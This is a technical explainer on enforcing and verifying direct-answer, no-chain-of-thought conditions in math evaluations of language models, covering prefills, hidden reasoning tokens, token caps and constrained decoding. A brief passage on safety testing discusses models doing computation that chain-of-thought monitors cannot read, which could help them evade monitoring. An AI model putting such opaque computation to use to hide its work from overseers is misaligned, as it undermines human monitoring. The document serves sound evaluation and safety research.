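# Enforcing and verifying no-reasoning conditions in direct-answer math evaluations

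## What a no-reasoning condition allows and forbids

A no-reasoning condition is a test rule that forbids a large language model from generating intermediate steps, visible or hidden, before its answer. An answer given without such steps is a direct answer. Most current models write out some working before they answer a maths problem, and they solve many more problems that way. Evaluators impose the rule to find out how much mathematics a model can do internally.

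Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. The model solved 45.2% when it answered directly and 90.6% when it could reason at length first.

### Where a model can compute

Models process and produce text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. As Raschka explains in a September 2026 article on model design, software splits the prompt into tokens, converts each one into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The values inside the layers are called activations. One run through the whole network is called a forward pass and produces one new token. The system appends that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the reply is complete.

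This loop limits what a model can work out in silence. In a standard model, a result that appears in a late layer has only one way back to an early layer: the model must write it down as a token and read it on the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this observation into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of operations, each waiting on the one before, that a model can perform between two points where a person could read what is going on. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they calculate a ceiling of 4,490 basic operations, and for the much larger Gemma 3 27B a ceiling of 11,662. Longer prompts barely raise it. Doubling the number of tokens adds eight operations for the small model. (These are limits on what the design permits, and a trained model may use far less.)

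A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate reasoning before its answer, which is called chain of thought (CoT). Generating a thousand tokens of CoT takes a thousand forward passes in sequence, and each pass can use the tokens that earlier passes produced.

Users can't see some of this text. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison noted that the o1 models, released in September 2024, introduced "reasoning tokens", which OpenAI billed for but did not show. OpenAI still hides these tokens. According to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them on a problem, and the developer sees a count and, on request, a summary. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. Apart from who can see it, this is ordinary chain of thought, in which the model generates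 tokens and then reads them.

A model can compute in visible text, in hidden text or in its activations. A no-reasoning condition forbids computation in either kind of text but allows it in the activations, because a model can't produce an answer without them.

A model can do a fair amount of internal computation even when it answers directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another determines the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. The same model takes two internal steps to name the capital of the state where Dallas is located, first activating a representation of Texas and then producing the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

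### Five runs of one problem

If 14 boxes hold 23 pens each and someone removes 57 pens, how many are left? The boxes start with 322 pens, so 265 are left. Here are five runs in which a model gets this right.

| Run | What the model generated before its answer | Satisfies the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| "265" | Nothing | Yes |
| "322 - 57 = 265" | The intermediate result and the subtraction | No |
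| "265" after hidden reasoning | Reasoning text that the provider withholds | No |
| "265" followed by an explanation | Nothing | Yes, if no hidden reasoning came first |
| "265" after a tool call whose comments contain the working | Code and comments | No |

The run "322 - 57 = 265" is only a few tokens long, but it includes an intermediate result. The model multiplied 14 by 23 without written help. It then had "322" in its context when it produced "265", so only a subtraction remained. An evaluator could cite this run as evidence that the model can do the multiplication directly, but not that it can do the whole problem directly.

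Experimental evidence supports taking such short steps seriously. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B problems of the same form. The model worked out a number b, used it to get a number a, and wrote both ("b = 5, a = 6"). Merin then altered the activations at the written digit of b, replacing the part that encoded b with the corresponding part from another problem. In 81% of pairs, the model then wrote the a that matched the replacement, so one written digit was enough to carry an intermediate result that the model relied on.

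A bare answer such as "265" is hard to judge because it looks the same with or without hidden reasoning. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes asking for only "hello world". The reply was four tokens long by the developer's count, but the usage record listed 192 reasoning tokens.

Even when no hidden text came before it, a bare "265" doesn't show what happened in the activations. The network may have formed 322 on the way. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) tested the small model LLaMA 3.2-3B by translating the state of each layer into the token it most favoured. For 2,799 of 4,401 arithmetic prompts, about 64%, the intermediate result was the top token at some layer. In the other prompts, the value may have been missing, or the method may have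 failed to read it. The condition also doesn't require any calculation, so a model that had memorised the answer to the pens problem would satisfy it.

The run with the explanation passes because the model wrote "265" before it began to explain, and later tokens cannot influence earlier ones. The scorer must mark the first answer, though. If the model writes "255", works through the problem and then corrects itself to "265", the corrected answer rests on a chain of thought. The explanation is also not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, but the researchers found that it had used a different method internally.

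A tool call is a request that a model writes for an outside program, such as a Python interpreter, to carry out. Comments are lines that the program ignores, so a comment reading "14 boxes of 23 is 322" is chain of thought written inside a tool call. Without the comments, the run would still break the no-reasoning condition, because the model would have generated an expression before its answer and the interpreter would have done the arithmetic. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar distinction in its work on opaque depth, where it does not count a computer that a model reaches through tool calls as part of the AI system. According to OpenAI, its current models can also think between tool calls, so a run with tools may contain hidden reasoning as well.

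### The condition stated exactly

A run satisfies the no-reasoning condition if no tokens come between the end of the evaluator's prompt and the first token of the answer, or if the evaluator fixed all such tokens in advance.

The second clause is there because evaluators often put text in that gap themselves. They commonly use a prefill, which is text such as "Answer:" that starts the model's reply and that the model must continue, or filler, such as a count from 1 to 300. Fixed text may let the network do more computation in its activations, but it can't pass along a result because its tokens are the same whatever the model has worked out. Tokens the model chooses can carry information from one forward pass to the next, and even a free choice between opening with "Answer:" and opening with "The answer is" could in principle carry one bit. A comment under Greenblatt's post makes the same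 distinction in response to a reader who cites theoretical results about intermediate tokens, noting that those results concern tokens the model chooses.

This definition allows two borderline cases. The first is an answer that takes several tokens. In the models Merin studied, each digit is a separate token, so a model answering 265 has already written the 2 and the 6 when it produces the 5. The second is a looped model, which passes its internal state through some of the same layers several times per token. The definition allows this because the extra computation stays in the activations.

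Latent reasoning is the difficult case, because the network feeds its internal state straight back in as the next input without writing a token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) developed their version of the depth measure, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, with such architectural changes in mind. By Redwood Research's accounting, a model that takes fifty latent steps has fifty times the opaque depth of a single pass. Read literally, the no-reasoning condition allows latent reasoning, because no text appears. That seems right if the evaluator wants to know what a model can do without readable reasoning, but it would be badly misleading to report the score as the work of one forward pass.

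### Enforcing, requesting and verifying

An evaluator can enforce a no-reasoning condition by making intermediate steps impossible, request it by telling the model not to write any, or verify it by checking afterwards whether any appeared. Published experiments usually mix these methods, and it helps to distinguish them.

Greenblatt's prompt told each model to answer immediately, with "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." A model can fail to follow this instruction. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also prefilled the reply with "Answer:", which enforces part of the condition because the model can't write anything before that label, though it can still write "322 - 57 = 265" after it. The other models did not accept a prefill, so Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, where it reinforces the instruction but doesn't enforce it.

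Switching off a model's thinking also enforces the condition only partly. Some OpenAI models accept "none" as a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it replies. This setting applies only to hidden thinking, so the model can still write out its working in the reply. Greenblatt makes this distinction when discussing a similar study of repeated prompts. That study appeared to use models with no separate thinking, which is a different test from allowing no output before the answer. Tools are easier to exclude because the evaluator can simply not supply any.

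In a September 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Subramani instructed the models to give the final answer on the first token, then checked for reasoning. The questions were chains of general knowledge rather than maths problems. Subramani ran 24 prompts, with 540 samples in total on Astra and another 540 on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The usage records showed zero reasoning tokens for every sample, and Subramani saw no reasoning in the output. This is much better than a request alone, but the count of hidden tokens comes from OpenAI, so the check is only as reliable as the company's records.

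The evaluator also has to decide how to score runs that fail verification. Dropping them will make the score too high if the model tends to write steps on problems it finds hard, because the remaining runs will lean towards easy ones. Counting them all as wrong can make the score too low, because the model might have got some of those problems right directly. Either way, readers need the compliance rate, the share of runs in which the model kept to the condition.

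### What leaked steps do to a result

Leakage is intermediate reasoning that appears in a run meant to have none, and even a small amount can distort a score. If a tenth of Greenblatt's direct runs had included full reasoning, and those runs were right 90.6% of the time, the overall score would have risen from 45.2% to 49.7%. Greenblatt's main finding for the same model is that filler raises its score from 45% to 51%. A leak of that size in only the filler runs could have produced most of that increase.

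Claims about mechanism depend even more on the no-reasoning condition. Kudo and colleagues had argued that language models compute sub-answers only while they write a chain of thought. Merin tested this on two-step problems that a model had answered directly and correctly. At all five tokens between the equation for the sub-answer and the final answer, Merin replaced the model's entire internal state with the state from a partner problem. If the model had been carrying the sub-answer along on its own, the final answer should have changed to match. It did so in 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when Merin replaced the state at the token of one of the original numbers. This is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' claim, though Merin does not rule out that the model carries a weak trace of the final answer before writing it. Merin reports that when the model writes out its steps, the method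 can no longer tell whether it had computed the sub-answer beforehand.

Safety testing also depends on enforcing the no-reasoning condition. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports a no-CoT time horizon for mathematics of 30.9 minutes for Astra, against 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measures how long humans take to solve problems that a model gets right half the time without chain of thought. Partly on that basis, the institute concluded that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, since a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot detect work done in the activations. If Astra had written its steps somewhere, the figure would not support that conclusion. The institute warns that contamination, meaning test problems that appeared in the training data, may have inflated the estimate. Stricter enforcement of the no-reasoning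 condition would not fix that, because an answer recalled from memory is also a direct answer.

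## Prompt experiments that ask for an immediate answer

The simplest way to impose a no-reasoning condition is to write a prompt that leaves the model little to do except answer. In December 2025, Greenblatt did this with 21 models from five developers in the experiments for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. The post gives the full prompt and the scores, so readers can see which parts of the method force a direct answer and which are only instructions to give one.

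### The prompt, piece by piece

Greenblatt starts each request with ten solved problems, formatted as earlier chat turns in which the user gives a problem and the assistant gives its answer. The eleventh user message contains the instruction to give just a number, in the form "Answer: [ANSWER]", followed by the real problem. The label "Answer:" comes next, as a prefill for Anthropic's models and at the end of the user message for the others.

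Like the instruction, the worked examples request an immediate answer but don't enforce one. They are a stronger request because language models tend to continue a pattern, and each of the assistant's ten previous replies in the conversation is just a number.

Greenblatt takes the examples from the same dataset as the test problem, so they also show the model what sort of problem to expect and what sort of number to give. If accuracy rises when an evaluator adds examples, the model may be complying more often, or it may have a better idea of the task.

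Only the prefill enforces anything, and only up to the colon. After that, the evaluator depends on the examples, the instruction and the scoring.

Google gives developers no way to switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt describes a workaround in a follow-up on chained factual questions, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026). Greenblatt sends the request through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, with a prefill and twenty examples instead of ten, and counts the answer as wrong if any reasoning comes back. Greenblatt calls this "somewhat hacky" and also uses it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini scores on the maths problems probably come from the same method.

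### Two sets of problems

Greenblatt generated 3,000 arithmetic problems by computer, and used only 600 of them in some experiments. Each is an expression with 5 to 7 operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99, written in the notation of the Python programming language. One of them is:

(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))

The double slash means "divide and round down". The innermost product, −35 times 23, is −805. Dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, and multiplying by −68 gives 1,836. Subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The first bracket is 133, so the answer is 2,034. Five of the six operations have to happen in order, and a model that answers directly must do them all without writing anything down. The expression is also very unlikely to be in its training data, so a right answer probably isn't recalled.

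The other set contains 907 competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and most of the rest come from Hungarian high-school competitions. Around 40 are from a recent Harvard–MIT tournament. One problem asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (answer: 105). Another asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11 (answer: 8). When each problem was repeated five times, Claude Opus 4.5 solved the octopus problem but not the palindrome one.

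Greenblatt put this set together because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorized the well-known collections. On past papers from the AMC and AIME, two American high-school contests, and similar sources, it got 80–90% of problems right when answering directly, and it did no worse on the hard ones. The replacement set is more obscure, but Greenblatt thinks most of its problems are probably somewhere in the training data, usually not next to their answers. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 extract the problems from PDFs without serious checking, and estimates that fewer than 98% of the recorded answers are correct.

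### Baseline scores

These are the direct-answer scores for twelve of the models, with one copy of the problem and no filler.

| Model | Generated arithmetic | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | 16.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
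| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 10.9% |

Small differences between these scores mean little, because a score near 45% on 907 problems has a margin of error of about 3 points either way from the choice of problems alone. Greenblatt also lists a second competition baseline for Gemini 3 Pro that is a point lower, at 46.1%.

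The two columns rank the models differently. GPT-5.2 scores almost 9 points higher than the Chinese open model Qwen3 on arithmetic but almost 5 points lower on the competition problems. Perhaps Qwen3 is better at algebra and word problems than at long sums. Its training data may also have included more of the competition problems. Either way, a single score for "direct-answer maths" would depend heavily on the mix of problems.

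Earlier tests of immediate answers had mostly found weak performance. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real. On two-step questions about real facts in Greenblatt's follow-up, GPT-4 answered 9.7% correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 46% even without filler.

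### Why the baselines are hard to compare across companies

Opus 4.5 scores 18 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the competition problems, but the test conditions differed slightly. GPT-5.2 had no prefill, so it could start its reply with anything.

The missing prefill is unlikely to explain the whole gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, though it could explain a few points of it. If GPT-5.2 were as good as Opus 4.5 and scored lower only because the scorer marked replies wrong when they had words before the number, it would have had to give such replies on about 40% of the competition problems and nearly half of the arithmetic ones. Greenblatt would probably have noticed failures on that scale.

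GPT-5.2's 27.0% could also be too high, and the true gap wider, if the model sometimes wrote a short intermediate step and the scorer accepted the number at the end. Compliance rates for each model would show which way the error goes, but Greenblatt's tables list only accuracy.

Comparisons within one model are more reliable. When Greenblatt tests Opus 4.5 with and without filler, both arms have the same prefill and ten examples. Leakage could still differ between the arms, but unequal prefill support can't be the cause. The same is true of comparisons between Anthropic's models of that period, such as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.

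### Which models still accept a prefill

Greenblatt's protocol no longer works in full on Anthropic's newer models. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, reports in its release notes, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), that Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject prefills, whether the request goes directly to Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that those two models still return an error when a request includes a prefill. Anthropic advises developers to put instructions instead in the system prompt, the standing text that sets out how a model should behave.

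An evaluator who gets an error at least knows that something is wrong. Agno's software now avoids the error by adding a user message after the prefill. That is sensible for most customers, but it would remove the only enforced part of a no-reasoning test without warning, because "Answer:" becomes a finished turn and the model starts a new reply. An evaluator who uses such a framework needs to check the request that reaches the model.

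Anthropic has also removed or weakened the other ways to get a direct answer from its newest models. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that developers can no longer turn thinking off, which Claude Opus 5 allowed at effort levels up to "high". Thinking is also always on in Fable 5.2, and asking for less of it has limited effect. In Anthropic's tests, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept the previous model, Fable 5.1, from thinking, but similar lines did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. The default is high. If an evaluator sent Greenblatt's prompt to Fable 5.2 at its default setting, the API would reject the prefill. Without the prefill, the API would accept the request, but the model would probably think before answering.

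Differences in prefill support make scores harder to compare over time as well as between companies. Claude Opus 4.5 was tested with a prefill, but Opus 5.5 can't be, so some of any difference between their scores may come from the change in method.

Evaluators now have a weaker set of tools for these models:

- Instructions still work to some extent. For GPT-6 Astra, Subramani put the demand for an immediate answer in a developer message, which sits above the user's message, and ended the question with a format line, such as a request for exactly one word.
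- Output formats can replace some of what a prefill did. The *Model Migration Guide* for Claude lists a setting that fixes the format of the reply as the most common substitute.
- Worked examples need no special support, because they are ordinary earlier messages.
- Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls the whole text that the model continues, so they can still prefill whatever they like.

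The evidence for Gemini covers only 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, accessed through OpenRouter. An evaluator using the same trick on a Gemini 4 model would have to test whether the prefill reaches the model.

### What each part contributes

An evaluator could measure the effect of each part of the protocol by running the same problems with the instruction alone, with examples added, with a prefill added, and with both added, then reporting the compliance rate and accuracy for each version. Greenblatt's two posts contain only parts of this comparison.

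A reader wondered whether filler helped because it implied that a correct answer was expected, rather than because of the extra tokens. To test this, Greenblatt reran Opus 4.5 on the competition problems with different wordings. The model scored 51.1% with filler and a sentence explaining it, 50.4% with filler but no explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt described the filler as "distractor tokens". When the prompt mentioned filler but didn't include any, the model scored 45.8%, close to the ordinary baseline of 45.2%.

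Rewording that sentence moved the score by less than a point, which is about six problems. But every version of the prompt also included the ten examples and the prefill. Wording may matter much more when the instruction is the only thing prompting an immediate answer, as it now is for many models.

There is better evidence on examples, although it comes from sums of facts rather than maths problems. A typical question asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Greenblatt reports these scores for Opus 4.5:

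| Worked examples | Copies of the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 64.7% |
| None | 5 | 84.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 85.7% |

When the question already appears five times, adding ten examples raises the score by only one point. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the examples. Greenblatt does not know why repeating the question can substitute for examples. The result is evidence against the idea that the model fails without examples because it has not understood the required format, since repeating a question gives the model no new information about the format.

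Neither experiment measures how often the models follow the instruction to answer immediately. The only evidence on this concerns the Gemini models, and Greenblatt reports most of it without numbers. He writes that using twenty examples "greatly reduces the rate at which these models reason", but does not give the rate before or after.

Whether a model obeys a prompt to answer immediately can depend on the temperature and the prefill. One hard question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, Gemini 3 Pro consistently reasoned despite the prompt. At temperature 0.3, it sometimes answered without reasoning. Greenblatt resampled until it did, and the answer was right 8 times out of 8. A longer prefill with different wording also stopped the reasoning on this question.

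Here the examples and the standard prefill were not enough to get an immediate answer, but a small change in sampling was. Resampling is a reasonable way to test whether a model can ever answer a question directly, but it is less suitable for measuring average accuracy because it effectively drops the runs that break the rule. On a set of similar questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave invalid replies so often in some conditions that Greenblatt left it out of the entire comparison of examples and repeats.

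### Do forced answers understate what a model can do?

Developers train reasoning models to think before answering. A prompt that makes such a model answer immediately puts it in a situation it rarely saw in training, and it might do badly for that reason alone. Greenblatt warns that the method behind the Gemini results "might degrade performance via being very out-of-distribution".

This could happen in two ways, which need different remedies. The model might break the rule by reasoning and lose the mark, or it might obey and give a worse answer than it could have reached internally under a more familiar prompt.

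Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.8% when filler was added, and rule-breaking may well explain the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 43.2% to 56.8% on the same problems, and Gemini 3 Pro itself improved with filler on the competition set, so it would be strange if counting to 100 had harmed only Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic. Greenblatt mentions that the Gemini models return reasoning much more often at some settings, and the scoring rule marks every such reply wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro stayed 53.2% accurate whenever it complied, a compliance rate of 60% would produce the lower score. This explanation is a guess, but without a compliance rate, readers can't tell how much of the drop came from rule-breaking and how much from wrong answers.

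The other possibility, that a model obeys but answers below its ability, is harder to test. On the sums of facts, Opus 4.5 went from 64.7% to 84.7% when the question was repeated, so its score on the plainest prompt was well short of what it could do without written steps. But repeated questions are hardly more familiar to a model than single ones, so the gain could just as well come from the extra room for computation. In that case, the low score would reflect a real limit of answering after one reading.

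The ranking of the models gives the objection little support. If unfamiliarity were a severe handicap, it should most hurt a model that always reasons, such as Gemini 3 Pro, yet that model has the highest baseline on both sets of problems. OpenAI's models fit the objection better. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI trained to reason, scores about the same as the older GPT-4.1, which has no separate thinking stage. That training may have done nothing for GPT-5.1's ability to answer immediately, or may have cancelled out other improvements. The two models may also just be similar in size, but OpenAI does not publish their sizes.

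Anthropic's Opus 4.5 beats Opus 4 by 8 points on the competition problems but does worse on the chained factual questions, with similar prompts. A general problem with immediate answers would not produce a gain on one task and a loss on the other. Greenblatt's post does not explain the result on the factual questions. A commenter suggests that Opus 4.5 may just be a smaller model, since it costs a third as much to use.

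None of this rules out a moderate penalty for unfamiliar prompts, and the penalty may differ from model to model. It is therefore safest to read a forced-answer score as a lower bound on what the model can do without writing steps, provided that no reasoning leaked. A lower bound is enough for an evaluator who worries about hidden ability, because a high one is already informative. It is much less useful for showing that a model can't do a kind of problem without writing steps. That would require trying several prompts, with and without examples and repeats, or training the model on direct answers for a while before testing it again.

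## Limits on the length and format of the answer

An evaluator can restrict the reply as well as the prompt. The four main ways are to cap the number of output tokens, accept only a number, offer a list of options, or use software that blocks any token that doesn't fit a required format. These limits matter more now that the newest Claude models reject prefills. However, all of them can leave some room for written steps, and a format can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to missing steps.

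### Capping the number of tokens

The evaluator sends a cap on output tokens with the request, and the provider's software stops generation when the output reaches it. The model usually has no information about the cap, so it doesn't shorten its working to fit.

The token cap has to be large enough for the longest answer in the test, which leaves spare room on problems with shorter answers. If one answer has ten digits and each digit is a token, the cap must be at least ten. On another problem, ten tokens may be enough for the model to write out a calculation such as "322-57=265".

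Whether a cap limits hidden reasoning depends on what the provider counts toward it. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning and visible text together. When a model reaches the cap, the response comes back with the status "incomplete", and this may happen before any visible text appears. *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, reports this outcome, with responses that contained reasoning items but no message. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* also describes a hard limit on thinking and reply combined.

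Google's documentation is less explicit about whether thinking counts toward the cap. Google defines the cap as the maximum number of tokens in the response, without mentioning thinking. But its advice on thinking levels explains that a lower level reserves more of the total output limit for the actual response, which implies that thinking counts. Users' records support this. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, NeonByteNomad posted a record from Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65,535 thinking tokens, no answer and "MAX_TOKENS" as the reason for stopping. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a developer capped the same model at 100 tokens and got an empty string.

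A small token cap is useful if it includes hidden reasoning, because it limits how much a model can reason before answering. Under a ten-token cap, a model that returns a complete three-digit answer can have reasoned for only a few tokens first. Under a one-token cap, a model that answers cannot have reasoned first. However, a model that always reasons first will return mostly empty replies under such caps. For ordinary use, OpenAI suggests initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens.

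### Accepting only a number or a letter

Greenblatt's prompt instructed the model to give "just the number". An evaluator can enforce this by rejecting every reply that isn't a number. But if the rule allows digits and minus signs in any order, "322-57" passes, and a scorer that simplifies expressions will mark it correct although the model never did the subtraction. To prevent this, the rule should allow a minus sign only at the start, and the scorer should not do any arithmetic.

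Multiple choice shortens the answer to a letter, which is usually one token and leaves no room for steps inside the answer. However, it also lets a model gain points by guessing. With four options, a model that can answer a share *p* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest will score *p* + (1 − *p*)/4 on average. A score of 45% would then mean that it could answer only about 27% of the questions without guessing.

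The options also give information away. If the problem is 347 × 286 and only one option ends in 2, a model can find the answer by multiplying 7 by 6. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) report a related effect on four-option science questions. The small model SmolLM3-3B scored 22.9% with free replies, below the 25% expected by chance, and enforcing a LaTeX format raised its score by 8.8 points. They attribute such gains to the narrower choice of outputs, not to better reasoning.

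### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding blocks every next token that would break a required format. A schema often defines this format by listing the reply's fields and the type of value each may hold. Many schemas describe JSON, a text format in which a reply might be {"answer": 265}.

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software sets the probability of every token the format doesn't allow to zero. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, *Z*, so that they add up to 1, and then picks a token.

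Suppose that each answer is one token and that, on the pens problem, a model gives "265" a probability of 0.25, the wrong answer "255" 0.30 and the word "Let" 0.45. A number-only format removes "Let", so *Z* is 0.55. The probability of "265" rises to 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45, and that of "255" rises to about 0.55.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that the right answer never becomes less likely in this way, provided that it fits the format and that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. Its new probability is its old one divided by the product of the *Z* values at its tokens. No *Z* is greater than 1, so the new probability can't be smaller than the old one.

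The proviso about earlier reasoning matters here because "Let" might have been the start of a chain of thought. If 90% of the replies that began with it would have ended in 265, the unrestricted model would be right 65.5% of the time (0.25 + 0.45 × 0.9), compared with 45% with the block in place. The proof doesn't cover this loss, which comes from the missing steps and is what a no-reasoning condition is supposed to produce.

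Enforcing a format can also cause errors, because the software checks only one token at a time. If a model is about to write "14 × 23 = 322", the software allows 14 because an answer could start with it. The software then blocks the multiplication sign, and 14 may become the answer. The prompt should therefore also describe the format. Lee and colleagues left out runs that enforced a format without mentioning it in the prompt, because the output was incoherent.

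### Formats that let steps back in

A reply can fit its schema and still contain a full chain of thought. One setup that Nguyen and colleagues tested uses a schema with a "reason" text field followed by an "answer" field. Lee and colleagues' math formats also put a reasoning section first. Both designs are sensible for ordinary use, but they make a no-reasoning test invalid because the model can reason before it answers. Putting the answer field first solves this problem.

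The type of the answer field also matters, because a text field can hold working as well as the answer. When Nguyen and colleagues wanted to enforce only the format, they allowed any text, so "322 - 57 = 265" would be valid. Their stricter schemas allowed only a non-negative integer for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and an integer from 0 to 999 for the AIME contest. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models may need to write down partial results, and that a rigid schema can push these into field names, quoted strings and arrays. A schema with a single integer field prevents models from putting partial results in any of those places.

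The software may also apply the schema to only part of the output, so an integer-only schema does not rule out hidden reasoning. The decoding tool that Nguyen and colleagues used can let a model write freely before the format takes effect, for up to 600 tokens in one of their configurations. In the thinking runs by Lee and colleagues, the format applied only to the reply that followed the model's reasoning.

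Forced function calls, which require the model to reply by filling in a program's inputs, are easy to mistake for direct answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a set of hard math problems fell to 10% under forced calls, and attributes this to the lack of reasoning before the call. But these replies had a median length of 328 tokens, compared with 752 for ordinary chain of thought. A bare answer would need far fewer, so the 10% is unlikely to measure direct-answer accuracy alone.

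### Answers with several digits

Even an integer-only schema lets a model use the first digits of a long answer while it produces the rest. The number of tokens in the answer depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. For 347 × 286 = 99242, some tokenizers make one token per digit. Others group up to three digits from the left, giving "992" and "42". If the answer is written as "99,242", these tokenizers might produce "99", "," and "242".

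Here is the product worked out by hand, starting from the right:

| Column | Products plus carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×6 = 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7×8 + 4×6 + 4 = 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 7×2 + 4×8 + 3×6 + 8 = 72 | 2 | 7 |
| Thousands | 4×2 + 3×8 + 7 = 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Ten-thousands | 3×2 + 3 = 9 | 9 | 0 |

When the answer is written from left to right, the model has to start with the leading 9, which depends on a carry that builds up through the other columns. Rounding the factors isn't enough to find this digit, because 350 × 290 is 101,500, which has six digits instead of five. The model must do much of the calculation before its first token, and the digits it has written help little with the rest. For example, the final 2 depends only on 7 × 6.

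If the model writes the digits in reverse, as 24299, it starts with the easiest one. Each written digit can also help with the next. For example, if the model has a rough estimate of 70 for the hundreds column, the written 2 narrows the total to 72, which gives a carry of 7. Accuracy would probably be higher because reversing the digits makes the task more like multiplication on paper, though without written carries.

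The no-reasoning condition allows both orders, but the reversed version passes more useful information through text, so evaluators shouldn't mix scores from the two. Testing a single forward pass requires single-token answers. AIME answers are single tokens if the tokenizer groups three digits, but most take several tokens if it splits every digit.

### How much accuracy formats cost

Early work attributed poor reasoning to strict formats. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared an enforced JSON mode, a written request for a format, and a free reply that a model then converted to the required format. Strict formats could lower performance on reasoning tasks, while converting the reply afterwards caused almost no loss. JSON mode improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance on a classification task. Later studies have tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing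 it.

Lee and colleagues gave ten models 500 competition math problems, along with science and logic questions, and switched thinking off. This table shows some of their math results for JSON. The models could still write out their reasoning inside the format.

| Model | Free reply | Change when the prompt requests JSON | Change when software also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | −6.8 points | −12.7 points |
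| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 88.2% | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.8% | +1.1 | +3.0 |

Across all tasks and formats, requesting a format lowered the six open models' scores by 3.9 points on average and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6, so Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the prompt. For JSON on math alone, the request still accounts for more of the loss, at about 6.6 points, but enforcement adds a further 4.3, which is not negligible.

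Some of this loss from formatting occurs because the models write out less of their working. In 71% of the comparisons, the structured reply was shorter than the free one, and right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most. When the models answered freely first and reformatted the answer in a second request, the average loss on math mostly disappeared. For Qwen3-32B, a loss of about 7 points became a gain of about 2.

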